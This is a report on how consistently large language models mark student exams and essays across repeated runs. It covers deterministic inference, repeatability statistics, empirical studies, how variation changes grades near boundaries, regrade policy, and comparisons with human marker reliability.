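In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model solve 1,319 school maths problems, always taking the most likely token and varying only the load on the server. The final answer changed on 33 problems, or 2.5%. Essay marks may well change more often, since different lines of working can lead to a maths problem's one right answer, but this experiment doesn't show whether they do.

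### The fix and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab's fix is to make the calculations *batch-invariant*, so that the server adds the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests it is handling. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The fix slows the software down because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In one test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of the routines.

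Engineers have since reduced the slowdown from making output repeatable. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models on a server, now have deterministic modes, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% in SGLang. The slowdown can be much worse. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer, the server slowed from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in short stretches with a fixed order of addition, and returns to the last matching token if the results differ. It checks only the requests that need repeatable output, which would suit a university server that both marks exams and answers chat messages.

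By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had cut the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant calculation as part of the original design, with negligible overhead when generating text. Slower generation is therefore becoming a weak reason for not offering repeatable output.

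A deterministic mode may still give different results for the same prompt. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define a system as deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws always lead to identical scores and tokens, whatever else the server is doing. They tested two versions each of the vLLM and SGLang modes by varying the batch, the way the server split up a long prompt, and its reuse of stored calculations. Three of the four versions passed every test with a Llama model, but all four failed some comparisons in every category with a Gemma model. They compared raw scores down to the last bit, so many of these mismatches would not have changed any words in the output. They also built a system that passed all of their tests on seven models. An institution that relies on a deterministic mode should therefore test it with its own model and server.

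A university can switch on such a mode if it runs an open model on its own machines, but if it uses a provider's model, the provider has to offer the mode.

### When the set-up changes

Even a fully deterministic model is guaranteed to give the same output only when the input is identical. If the tutor changes "uses evidence" to "supports claims with evidence", the model is continuing a different text, and every probability in its reply can shift.

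Adding marked examples to the prompt can make marking worse, though many guides recommend it. When Tonmoy and colleagues added one or three examples, agreement with the examiner fell in every configuration that returned usable marks. In the bioscience study by Kay and colleagues, giving ChatGPT human marks and feedback helped only slightly and inconsistently.

The order of the criteria can affect marks for the same reason that an early word can. If the model marks argument first and gives it a low mark, that mark becomes part of the text it uses to produce the mark for style. Reversing the order removes that influence but may create another, because the mark for style now comes before the mark for argument. A department can measure this effect for its own criteria by marking a sample of essays several times in each order, so that it doesn't mistake run-to-run variation for an effect of order.

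If a tutor pastes thirty essays into one conversation, their order can affect the marks. The model processes the twelfth essay together with the first eleven and their marks, so a middling essay may get a different mark after three excellent essays than after three poor ones. Starting a new conversation for each essay removes the problem, provided that the chatbot doesn't carry over notes from earlier conversations or standing instructions that the tutor has forgotten. OpenAI's guide warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to information in its context, and strongly recommends checking any instruction files the model can access.

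Handwritten work adds another step at which the input can change. If a language model transcribes the scan, it may read a smudged "1843" correctly in one run and as "1848" in the next. The marking model would then get a different essay from the same paper. Tonmoy and colleagues point out that a plain-text transcription can also lose diagrams, layout and crossed-out work. Their models marked images of the pages directly, which avoids transcription but adds a new setting, image resolution. Because of memory limits, they gave one model images of 768 pixels on the long side and the others 1,280.

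### Updates by the provider

The tutor causes most of these changes and could avoid them, but a provider's update can alter marks when nobody at the university has changed anything. According to Google Cloud's page on generation settings, a different model can give a different response even with the same seed.

Providers partly solve this by selling dated versions that stay available for a while. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which a university could have chosen in August 2025 and kept through the following academic year. OpenAI has announced that it will shut this version down on 11 December 2026, and AWS says it will retire Claude Fable 5.1 no sooner than September 2027. The newest models on OpenAI's list, including GPT-6 Astra, appear only under undated names, so a university cannot tell from the name alone whether it is still using the version it tested.

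A department needs to test its AI marking again after even a small model update. In a guide for software developers, Anthropic describes the move from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 as mostly a matter of changing the model's name, but then lists several differences, three of them in how the model behaves during long tasks with tools. The guide doesn't cover marking, so a department would have to re-mark a set of old essays to see whether the marks had changed.

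The same model can also perform differently depending on who runs it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites such differences between providers of identical open models, which may come from the providers' software and how much they compress the model's numbers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier work in which the number and type of GPUs changed reasoning models' output even without random sampling.

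### What an institution can fix and record

| Source of variation | Can an institution fix it? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Only if the model accepts temperature 0 or a seed | Both settings, and whether the model actually uses them |
| Rounding | On its own servers, with a deterministic mode that it has tested; otherwise only if the provider offers one | Server software and mode, number format, hardware |
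| Wording and order of criteria | Yes | The full text of the request |
| Other essays and earlier conversation | Yes, with a new conversation for each essay and no stored notes | The full text of the request, including standing instructions |
| Handwriting recognition | Partly, by transcribing once, checking the result and reusing it | The scan, the transcript and any corrections |
| Model version | Until the provider retires it; indefinitely for an open model on its own servers | Exact model name, provider, date and reasoning level |

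A complete record would let the tutor check whether Monday's and Tuesday's requests were the same, but even with it, the tutor might not be able to reproduce the 58. If a student appeals in January 2027 against a mark from "gpt-5-2025-08-07", OpenAI's shutdown date for that model will have passed, so the university needs to have kept the original reply as well as the settings.

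## How much marks vary between runs

The earlier example of a 58 on Monday and a 64 on Tuesday was invented. Researchers measure how much real marks vary by having a model mark the same scripts several times. In recent studies of whole exams, most marks moved by less than 6 points out of 100, but every model changed some marks. The variation in the same set of marks can look more or less serious depending on the measure.

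### Five measures of repeatability

Suppose two classes have five essays each, a model marks every essay three times, and the pass mark is 60. The mixed class has both very weak and very strong essays, while the essays in the similar class are all middling.

| Essay | Mixed class: runs 1, 2, 3 | Similar class: runs 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 40, 40 | 58, 58, 58 |
| B | 49, 52, 49 | 58, 61, 58 |
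| C | 61, 59, 60 | 61, 59, 60 |
| D | 68, 70, 72 | 59, 61, 63 |
| E | 82, 79, 79 | 64, 61, 61 |

The model's marks vary equally between runs in both classes. Essay B, for example, gets 1 mark less than its average in two of the three runs and 2 marks more in the third, in both classes. Only the essays' average marks differ between the classes, yet three of the five usual measures change.

| Measure | Mixed class | Similar class |
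|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Standard deviation of one essay's marks | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Essays with the same mark in every run | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Kendall's W (stability of the ranking) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Essays whose pass or fail result changes | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Most of the studies below that report an ICC use this version:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{n(A - C)}{nA + RB + (nR - n - R)\,C}$$

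Here $n$ is the number of essays and $R$ the number of runs. The other three terms are mean squares, which measure spread. $A$ reflects how much the essays' averages differ, $B$ how much the runs' averages differ, and $C$ the remaining variation. $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 2.75 in both classes, but $A$ is 750 in the mixed class and only 7.5 in the similar one. As with any reliability coefficient, the value can be high because the marks are stable or merely because the students differ greatly.

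The standard deviation of one essay's marks is easier to use, because a student can compare it with the distance to a grade boundary. But researchers usually report an average over all scripts. In a large exam, that average can be small even if a handful of scripts have marks that move by 10, because hundreds of others have marks that do not move at all.

Exact repeatability is the share of scripts that get the same mark in every run. It counts a change of half a mark the same as a change of ten. It tends to fall as researchers add runs, and it is lower on a fine scale than on a coarse one. A high figure can make a model look better than it is, because a model that gives every script full marks is perfectly repeatable.

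Kendall's W measures whether the runs put the essays in the same order. For each essay, one adds up its ranks across the runs. $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, and

$$W = \frac{12S}{R^2(n^3-n)}$$

The order in the mixed class never changes, so W is 1. In the similar class, a shift of two marks reorders the essays, and W drops to 0.67 (after the usual correction for tied ranks). A run that is 5 marks harsher for everybody doesn't lower W, since the order stays the same. With three runs, random orders give a W of about a third rather than zero, and many ties can make the uncorrected value much lower than that.

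The share of students whose pass or fail result changes between runs matters most to students. It is three times as high in the similar class because the essays there are clustered near the pass mark. Like the ICC, this share depends on the class as well as the model.

### Exams that a model can check point by point

The most detailed figures come from the June 2026 mathematics entrance exam for engineering students in Wallonia, Belgium. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter and faster models, mark 435 handwritten geometry scripts four times. The exam had 28 marking criteria and was worth 40 points. For each question, the model received an image of the student's answer and a list of criteria. It wrote a justification and feedback, then answered yes or no to each criterion.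 Ordinary software, not the model, added up the points.

The ICC was 0.991, and a script's marks in any two runs differed by 0.58 points on average. Any two runs gave the same total for 67.5% of scripts, but all four runs did so for only 49.0%. For 87% of scripts, the highest and lowest totals were at most 2 points apart. For 30 scripts (7%), they were more than 3 points apart.

The pass or fail result was the same in all four runs for 94.7% of students. The other 23 would have passed in some runs and failed in others. Their scripts averaged 19.88, and the pass mark was 20. Schaus and Ronval conclude from this average that such changes are strictly confined to scripts right at the pass mark, but a mix of scripts well above and well below 20 could produce the same average. The small ranges still make it likely that most of the 23 scripts were right at the pass mark.

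The study repeated the marking for only one of its four exams, geometry, where the model's marks were closest to the human ones. Marks for the trigonometry exam, where the match was weakest, may vary more.

Marks for typed explanations can be about as steady. In an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, an AI system using Claude Opus 4.6 examined students on the code they had submitted (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026, *Explain Your Code*). One agent (a model with its own instructions and inputs) asked three questions in a typed dialogue, and another marked the transcript out of 100. When the researchers had the marking agent mark 50 of the transcripts five more times, the ICC was 0.978 and the standard deviation of one transcript's marks was 1.7 points.

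The five marks were within 5 points of one another for 44 of the 50 transcripts. For the other six, they were 6 to 12 points apart. The system uses a table of bands to convert the average score for the answers into a mark, so a half-point change on one answer can move the average into another band and change the mark by a large amount.

Marks would probably vary more if the marking were done from scratch. The marking agent was given the scores that the examining agent had recorded for each answer during the exam, and these stayed the same in every repeat. A new exam would also bring new questions. Students' marks on two different exercises correlated at only 0.31, partly because a student may understand one piece of code better than another.

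A third agent marked code quality and was almost perfectly repeatable, with an ICC of 0.999. Yet on the last exercise it deducted points in 148 of 216 reviews for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. The course later added 7 points to each affected student's code score. Rerunning the reviews would not have exposed the mistake, because the agent would have made it again.

There is less evidence on handwritten exams with several types of question. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model read files and carry out a long task by itself. The tool, also running on Claude Opus 4.6, marked 15 computer graphics exams from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia twice, a week apart. The students wrote in a mixture of Arabic and English. The ICC was 0.96, and each exam's two marks differed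 by 0.78 out of 20 on average and by 2 at most.

No paper changed grade between the two runs, but 15 papers are too few for this to be very reassuring. Even if 18% of papers would change grade in the long run, a sample of 15 would show no change about one time in twenty. The cause of the variation in marks is also uncertain. Claude Code split the papers into batches, each marked by a separate copy of the model, and used fewer copies in the second run. Some papers may therefore have been marked after different papers the second time, which can affect a mark, just as earlier essays can affect later marks when thirty are pasted into one conversation.

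### Partial credit and judgements of quality

Marks look much less stable when a model can award any fraction of the marks for a criterion. This was so for the fine-tuned models that Tonmoy and colleagues tested on university exams, though their ICCs make them look considerably better:

| Fine-tuned model | ICC | Same mark in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.874 | 49.8% |
| Pixtral | 0.862 | 36.4% |
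| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.790 | 41.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL has the lowest ICC of the three models but agreed best with the examiner. The mixture of criteria, whose maximum marks range from 0.5 to 4, probably also raises the ICCs. A criterion worth 4 marks will usually get a higher mark than one worth half a mark, and the formula counts that difference as variation between the items marked.

The test used random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which Tonmoy and colleagues advise against for marks that students will receive. Their figures therefore come from a setting that a careful university would avoid if it could change the model's temperature.

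Marking a whole project takes still more judgement. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Alexander had seven models write data science projects and mark them. No students took part, but the assignment and the 26-item rubric came almost unchanged from a third-year statistics course. Each finished project was marked three times by the same model. The three marks were identical for 12% of projects, and on average they differed by almost 4 percentage points.

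Marks from GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 varied by about 2 points between runs, and those from GLM-5.3 Flash by 5. The models rank differently by how often they repeated a mark exactly. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same mark three times to 33% of its projects, while GPT-6 Luna did so for none, although the marks of both typically varied by about 4 points. Much of Gemini's repeatability came from marks already at the top of the scale, because it gave 100% to half of the work it marked.

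This variation matters for practice work too. The models revised their projects twice after receiving feedback, and 51% of the changes in score after the second revision were smaller than the marker's variation on an unchanged project. A student whose mark rises from 62 to 65 after a revision cannot tell from the marks alone whether the revision helped.

An earlier study of university essays seems to show far worse repeatability. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues had five models each mark 67 Italian psychology essays three times at a temperature of 0.25. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 3.1 and DeepSeek Prover v2. Kendall's W ranged from 0.00 to 0.42 across the models and criteria, and no value was statistically significant. Even the highest value corresponds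 to an average rank correlation of only 0.13 between runs.

But the marks were so close together that there was hardly any order to preserve. Claude's average marks for the essays all lay between 28 and 30 out of 30, so a change of one mark could move an essay past much of the class. On one criterion, how relevant the project was to well-being, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 6.00 out of 6 because they gave almost everyone full marks in every run, and W was 0.00. Random orders would give a W of about a third, so values this close to zero indicate ties rather than widely varying marks.

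Gaggioli and colleagues describe the models as highly consistent in one place and weakly reliable in another. Both descriptions have some basis, because the average marks barely changed between runs while the ranking of the essays changed a lot. More seriously, the marks hardly distinguished one essay from another and had almost no relation to the human marks.

### What makes marks steadier

Splitting a mark into many small decisions steadies the total because accidental changes partly cancel out. Suppose an exam worth $M$ points has $m$ criteria of equal weight, and in any run the model answers yes to each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the total is then

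$$\sigma = M\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With four times as many criteria, the standard deviation would be half as large. The geometry exam allows a rough check of the formula. Any two runs disagreed on 1.61% of the yes-or-no decisions. The chance of such a disagreement is $2p(1-p)$, so $p(1-p)$ averaged about 0.008, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.68 points out of 40. The actual standard deviation was about 0.81 points. This is fairly close, given that one misread line can affect several criteria and the criteria may not carry equal weight.

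A model can be consistent on single decisions and still change about half of the totals, because each total depends on many decisions. All four runs agreed on 97.07% of the decisions. If disagreements were independent, the chance of agreement on all 28 criteria for a script would be $0.9707^{28}$, or 43%, which is not far from the 49% of scripts whose total never changed.

Yes-or-no questions with clear answers probably do more than a long rubric to keep marks consistent between runs. Alexander's project rubric had almost as many items as the geometry exam had criteria. Gemini 3.8 Flash marked both, and its marks differed between runs by about 4% of the scale on the projects but only 1.4% on the exam. Many of the project items, such as the discussion and the prose, require a judgement of quality, whereas most of the geometry criteria are about whether a particular step is right. The fine-tuned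 models also marked one criterion at a time, but they could choose among many fractions of a mark rather than just yes or no.

In the geometry exam, too, the least stable criteria were for an open-ended proof, where the model had to decide whether the student's argument was sufficient. On two of these criteria, the four runs agreed for only 88% and 92% of scripts. Agreement was generally above 96% for equations, coordinates and exact numerical values.

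Drawings seem especially hard to mark consistently. In the computer graphics exam, Claude Code repeated its mark on the drawing question for only 5 of 15 papers, compared with 72 of 75 marks on multiple-choice questions. These rates are not quite comparable, because the drawing was worth 3 marks and each multiple-choice question only 1, so the drawing's mark had more ways to change. The ICC for the drawing question was 0.52, compared with around 0.8 for the written, analytical and evaluative questions, but with so few papers, the confidence interval for the drawing's ICC runs from 0.01 to 0.80.

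In an earlier study, *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini mark the exam papers of 296 students at ETH Zurich. The model marked one page at a time, with an image of the matching page of the mark scheme. Its marks agreed well with those of the teaching assistants on written explanations and chemical reactions, but less well on numerical and graphical tasks. Agreement with human markers does not show that the marks are repeatable, but the result adds to the doubts about drawings. It also suggests that numerical work is not always easy to mark, even though it was among the most stable parts of the geometry exam.

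Consistency also depends on the model, and newer models are not always more consistent. In the bioscience study by Kay and colleagues, GPT-4o's essay marks varied less between runs than those of the later GPT-5.1 Instant. Marks on single criteria in that study were less stable than the totals, as one would expect if changes partly cancel out.

Temperature has the clearest effect because researchers can change it while keeping everything else the same. AlGhamdi cites an experiment by Xue and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked short answers five times at each of two temperatures. Chance-corrected agreement between runs was 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. Xue and colleagues also found that a model's consistency with itself was not associated with its accuracy against human markers.

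### Comparisons that the studies do not allow

| Study | Model | Work marked | Runs | ICC | Same mark in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaus and Ronval | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 435 geometry scripts | 4 | 0.991 | 49% |
| Sarne and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 exam transcripts | 5 | 0.978 | – |
| AlGhamdi | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 computer graphics exams | 2 | 0.96 | – |
| Tonmoy and colleagues | Three fine-tuned open models | 291 single criteria | 5 | 0.79–0.87 | 36–50% |
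| Alexander | Seven current models | AI-written projects | 3 | – | 12% |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | Five models available in 2025 | 67 essays | 3 | – | – |

As a share of the scale, the geometry marks varied slightly more between runs than the code exam marks. The standard deviation of one script's marks was about 0.8 out of 40 in geometry, equivalent to 2.0 out of 100, compared with 1.7 for the code exam. Geometry still has the higher ICC because its marks differed much more from one student to another.

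The figures in the last column vary in whether they cover three, four or five runs, whole exams or single criteria, and coarser or finer scales. The 49% for geometry is for whole exams, so it isn't directly comparable with the 49.8% for the best fine-tuned model, which is for single criteria. A model that changed half of its marks on single criteria would leave very few exam totals unchanged.

Pass and fail results are just as hard to compare. Results changed for 23 of 435 geometry students over four runs, while none of the 15 computer graphics papers changed grade over two runs. More runs give a result more chances to change. Neither figure applies to a class with a different number of students near a grade boundary.

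The time between runs matters because over a long gap marks can vary for other reasons, such as a model update. The model is unlikely to have changed within a week, especially since AlGhamdi fixed its version. Pack and colleagues, whose 2024 study he cites, waited at least 90 days between markings, so the variation they measured could include the effects of updates by the providers. It is unclear whether the runs in another study, by Flodén, were independent. ChatGPT 3.5 changed 40% to 45% of its letter grades in that study. AlGhamdi attributes this to repeated marking in the same chat, but elsewhere in his paper he writes that Flodén used a new chat for every marking.

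None of these studies had the same model mark the same scripts both with yes-or-no criteria and with a single overall mark. The case for small criteria therefore rests on comparisons between different exams and on the mathematical argument that errors on separate criteria cancel out when the marks are added up. A department could test this on its own courses by having a model mark one set of old scripts both ways, several times each. It would also need to compare both sets of marks with human ones, because a list of yes-or-no questions may produce steadier marks by leaving out whatever is hard to judge.

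## When variation changes a grade

A difference of a mark or two between runs leaves most students' grades unchanged, but it can change the degree class of a student close to a grade boundary. A simple probability calculation shows how many students are that close.

### One script near a boundary

Suppose that a model's marks for one script follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The chance that a run falls below the boundary $b$ is

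$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{b-m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. Two independent runs give different grades if the first falls below the boundary and the second does not, which has probability $p(1-p)$, or if the reverse happens, which is equally likely. They therefore disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$.

Kay and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.5 marks when GPT-4o marked bioscience essays. With that spread and a boundary of 70, a script that averages 70.5 is a third of a standard deviation above the boundary. The probability that a run marks it below the boundary is $p = \Phi(-0.33) = 0.37$, so two runs disagree on the grade $2 \times 0.37 \times 0.63$, or 47%, of the time, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A script that averages 73 is two standard deviations above the boundary, so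 $p$ is 0.023 and two runs disagree about 4% of the time.

| Distance of the script's average from the boundary | Two runs disagree, $s$ = 1.5 | Two runs disagree, $s$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 marks | 50% | 50% |
| 1 mark | 38% | 47% |
| 2 marks | 17% | 38% |
| 3 marks | 4% | 27% |
| 5 marks | 0.1% | 9% |

### A whole year group

Suppose 200 students take a course with grade boundaries at 40, 50, 60 and 70. Their scripts' average marks over many runs are normally distributed with mean 62 and standard deviation 10, and $s$ is 1.5 for every script. How many students would get a different grade if the model marked every script again?

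Two runs on the same script are on average $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.69 marks, apart. The student's grade changes if a boundary lies in that gap. For each boundary, the share of students affected is close to 1.69 times the share of students per mark at that point on the scale, which is the height $f(b)$ of the cohort's bell curve:

$$\text{share who change grade} \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \sum_b f(b)$$

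| Boundary | Students per mark at the boundary | Students whose two runs fall on different sides |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 1.94% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 3.91% | 6.6% |
| 70 | 2.90% | 4.9% |

The total is about 15%, or 31 of the 200 students. Yet the ICC is 100/(100 + 2.25), or 0.98, which looks excellent.

The ICC does not show these changes because it does not account for the width of a grade. If boundaries came every 10 marks along the whole scale, about 17% of students (1.69/10) would change grade, almost regardless of how widely the class was spread. The share is a little lower here, mainly because there is no boundary at 80. With a standard deviation of 2 marks, as for GPT-5.1 Instant in the bioscience study, about 20% of this cohort would change grade.

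Exam researchers have found much the same with human marks. In a 2005 review of research on marking, Meadows and Billington cite Dylan Wiliam's calculation that England's national tests at Key Stage 3 (ages 11 to 14) would have put 24% of pupils in the wrong level even with a reliability of 0.95. They also describe a 1992 study by Taylor in which moderators re-marked coursework for GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16. Marks from pairs of moderators in English and maths correlated at 0.87 to 0.97, but about 20% of the candidates in the study would have received a different grade.

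The 15% depends on several assumptions. The formula ignores rounding, but if the software rounds marks to whole numbers, 69.5 is enough for a 70. This cuts the chance of disagreement for the script averaging 70.5 from 47% to 38% but hardly changes the figure for the cohort. Real marks probably also include more large jumps than a bell curve allows, as they did for a few transcripts in the code exam that Sarne and colleagues studied. For a given standard deviation, more large jumps mean fewer grade changes overall, but some of them affect students who were well clear of a boundary. The calculation also assumes that runs differ only by chance, whereas a model update that made every mark one point lower would lower some grades and raise none.

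### What a recorded result needs

When the essay is a draft, the variation does those 31 students almost no harm. A student who gets 69 on one run and 71 on another concludes that the essay is on the edge of a First, which is true and useful.

A degree record needs one final result, so it can't include "on the edge of a First". When that result is a grade, readers can't tell how close the mark was to a boundary. Meadows and Billington report that Wiliam saw a good reason for grades, because they avoid implying that 75% is reliably better than 74%. But grades encourage people to believe that a B is clearly better than a C, when a single mark may separate the two students and the one with the C may have the higher true score.

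Students who compete for the same places also need equal treatment. Ofqual's Condition H1.1 requires exam boards to apply marking criteria consistently "regardless of the identity of the Assessor, Learner or Centre" (quoted in Williamson). The condition does not mention a single assessor who gives the same script 69 and then 71, but it would make little sense to require consistency between two examiners and not from one.

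The reasons must also support the recorded mark. One run may produce a 69 with a comment about thin evidence, and another a 71 with praise for the argument. Both comments can be fair and useful to a student revising a draft, but neither explains why the essay is or isn't a First. Human examiners have a similar weakness. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) mentions a study in which examiners gave essays similar overall scores but justified them very differently.

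Finally, a student who thinks a recorded mark is wrong needs someone who can examine and correct it. Bauckham (2026), writing in *Ofqual boss* as head of the regulator, calls the right to challenge a mark a basic principle underpinning public trust. He objects that AI marks are much harder to explain or scrutinise. With a language model, it is also tempting to run the essay again instead of examining the mark.

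### The student who asks for a regrade

Suppose a model gives the history student's final essay 58, which is 2 marks below the next grade, and the university records that mark. The student asks for a regrade, and the same model gives the unchanged essay 61. The university then has to decide which mark should stand.

Keeping the higher mark is generous, but it favours students who ask for a regrade. If the essay would average 59 over many runs, each run has about a 25% chance of reaching 60. A student willing to ask for one regrade has a 44% chance of getting the higher grade, and one willing to ask for two has a 58% chance. A classmate with an equally good essay who accepts the first mark still has a 25% chance. If all 200 students in the example above had one regrade and kept the better mark, about 15 would go up a grade and none would go down.

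A university could instead let the newer mark stand, whether higher or lower. This barely helps, because a student on 58 has little to lose by asking for a re-mark and a student on 61 has no reason to ask.

The 61 does not show that the 58 was a mistake either. The two marks average 59.5 and, in a cohort like the one above, the essay's long-run average has about a two in three chance of being below 60.

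English school exams had this problem with human markers, and Ofqual decided that the first mark should normally stand. OCR's *"New era in fairness" for marking reviews* (2016), an exam board notice, explains that from that summer boards had to tell reviewing examiners not to change a mark unless there was a clear marking error. Ofqual (2016) argued that it would be unfair to replace a sound mark only for the students who ask. Great Marlow School's *Post Results Services and Appeals Policy* (2026) explains that a reviewer now looks for administrative errors, failures to apply the mark scheme to answers that are either right or wrong, and unreasonable academic judgement, but does not re-mark the script.

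Reviewers found it hard to stop giving second opinions. Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers marking changes* reports that the number of GCSE grades changed after review rose from 48,430 in 2016 to 73,840 in 2017. Ofqual responded by insisting that reviewers only correct errors, and not give pupils the benefit of the doubt or substitute their own academic judgement.

According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), 24.1% of the GCSE grades that schools challenged that summer went up and fewer than 0.1% went down, although marks fell in about 11% of the exam papers and other components reviewed. Grades hardly ever fell because schools mostly challenge where there is something to gain. The grade they challenged most often was a 3, just below the 4 that pupils need for many further courses. Either real errors or chance differences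 between two markers would produce this pattern, and the figures cannot distinguish between them. In 2016 the average fee for a challenge was about £31 for a GCSE unit and £45 for an A level unit (A levels are the exams taken at about 18). It was charged only if the reviewer found no error, so families and schools with money could more easily take the risk.

By the same reasoning, the history student should keep the 58 unless someone finds something wrong with it. Ofqual's rule works because an examiner made a judgement and a reviewer can test whether it was reasonable. A second run only produces another mark, without testing the first. A workable appeal against an AI mark would therefore need a person to read the essay and decide whether the criteria allow a 58, especially in England and Wales, where outside reviewers of university complaints do not reconsider academic judgement. If a university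 believes that a second run makes marks more accurate, it should run every essay twice before releasing results.

### Human markers vary too

Human markers also vary, often by much more than 1.5 marks, and universities award degrees on their judgement every year. Anyone who objects to AI marks because a second run might change the grade has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to human marks, which a second professor might also change.

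Even the same marker does not always agree with their earlier judgement. Meadows and Billington describe an exercise at California State University in which readers scored the same two essays twice, a year apart, on a six-point scale. Only 20% of the second scores matched the first, and 58% were within one point. One point could separate a pass from a fail. The essays markers have just read also influence their scores. In a 1975 experiment by Hales and Tokar, student teachers gave two average essays lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Later experimenters warned markers about this effect and gave them model essays for comparison, but it persisted. A tutor can prevent the same problem in a language model by opening a new conversation.

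Two studies that Meadows and Billington summarise reach opposite conclusions about whether university marking is good enough:

- Laming (1990) examined the marks that pairs of markers gave independently to answers in a university exam. The correlations between the two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 in one year and from 0.13 to 0.37 in the next. He concluded that marking in the second year was too imprecise to support the degree classes that students received.
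- Dracup (1997) found correlations from 0.47 to 0.93 for the compulsory units of a psychology degree. For some optional units, the two sets of marks were not significantly correlated. But when he averaged each student's marks across all units, the correlation between first and second markers was 0.93, and he judged the degree classes adequately reliable.

If marks in the 200-student cohort had a repeatability of only 0.72, Laming's best figure, about half the students would get a different grade from the second marker, compared with 15% from the model's second run. Dracup's more reassuring conclusion comes from adding up marks across many units, so that a harsh marker in one can cancel out a generous marker in another. A student whose result depends on a single essay doesn't get that benefit.

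The most extensive figures come from English school exams. For *Marking consistency metrics* (Ofqual, November 2018), Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marks from the summer 2017 exams. Exam boards slip answers that senior examiners have already marked into other examiners' work, typically about 5% of the total, and record how far each examiner's mark is from the senior examiner's "definitive" mark. Rhead and colleagues used these differences and the normal distribution to calculate the chance that a candidate would receive the definitive grade, much as in the calculation above. For whole qualifications, the chance ranged from 0.52 in a combined English language and literature qualification to 0.96 in a maths one. In every qualification, at least 95% of candidates would get the definitive grade or one next to it.

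Grades were less reliable for single papers than for whole qualifications, because marking differences partly cancel out when a board adds the papers together. In another study, Ofqual had examiners mark the same 100 complete scripts online, and their marks varied a little more than in the routine data.

Dennis Sherwood, who wrote a book about grading errors, concludes from the 2018 figures that about one school exam grade in four is wrong. That is the argument of *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by HEPI, a higher education think tank. "Wrong" is too strong, because it assumes that the senior examiner's mark is the only right one. Rhead and colleagues point out that an answer can have more than one legitimate mark, and that their percentages would be higher if the data included the other legitimate marks. Still, the distinction may not comfort a student who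 would have received a different grade from another examiner.

Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, also points out that 38.8% of the component marks reviewed that year were changed, and asks how many errors remain among the 97.1% that nobody reviewed. There must be some, but probably at a much lower rate, because schools can pick the scripts that look wrong. Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025) explains that schools can see marked GCSE scripts before deciding whether to request a review. In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual said that marking is generally good and about as consistent as in other countries.

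The model in the cohort example compares well with these figures. It would give about 89% of students the grade that matches their average mark over many runs, which is closer to Ofqual's figure for maths than to its figure for English. But this only compares the model with itself, while Ofqual compares examiners with a senior colleague. In the bioscience study, some of ChatGPT's marks were far from the human marker's. The fact that human markers also vary is therefore a good reason not to ban AI marks merely because they change between runs, but it does not show that the marks are right.

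### Random error and bias

Some people would argue that random variation is one of the more forgivable faults in a marker. Newton (2023), whom Williamson cites, observes that parents, students and the public tolerate random error in marking better than bias. He explains this by treating qualifications as a social contract in which society agreed to give out opportunities according to what people have learned, instead of through bribes or family connections. A biased examiner breaks that agreement, but random error involves neither prejudice nor partiality, so it is "almost fair by definition".

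If Newton is right, universities should worry less about marks that vary between runs than about the possibility that a model marks some groups of students more harshly than others. Bauckham cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm appeared to treat racial and ethnic groups differently, and a model could do this even if it gave the same work the same mark on every run.

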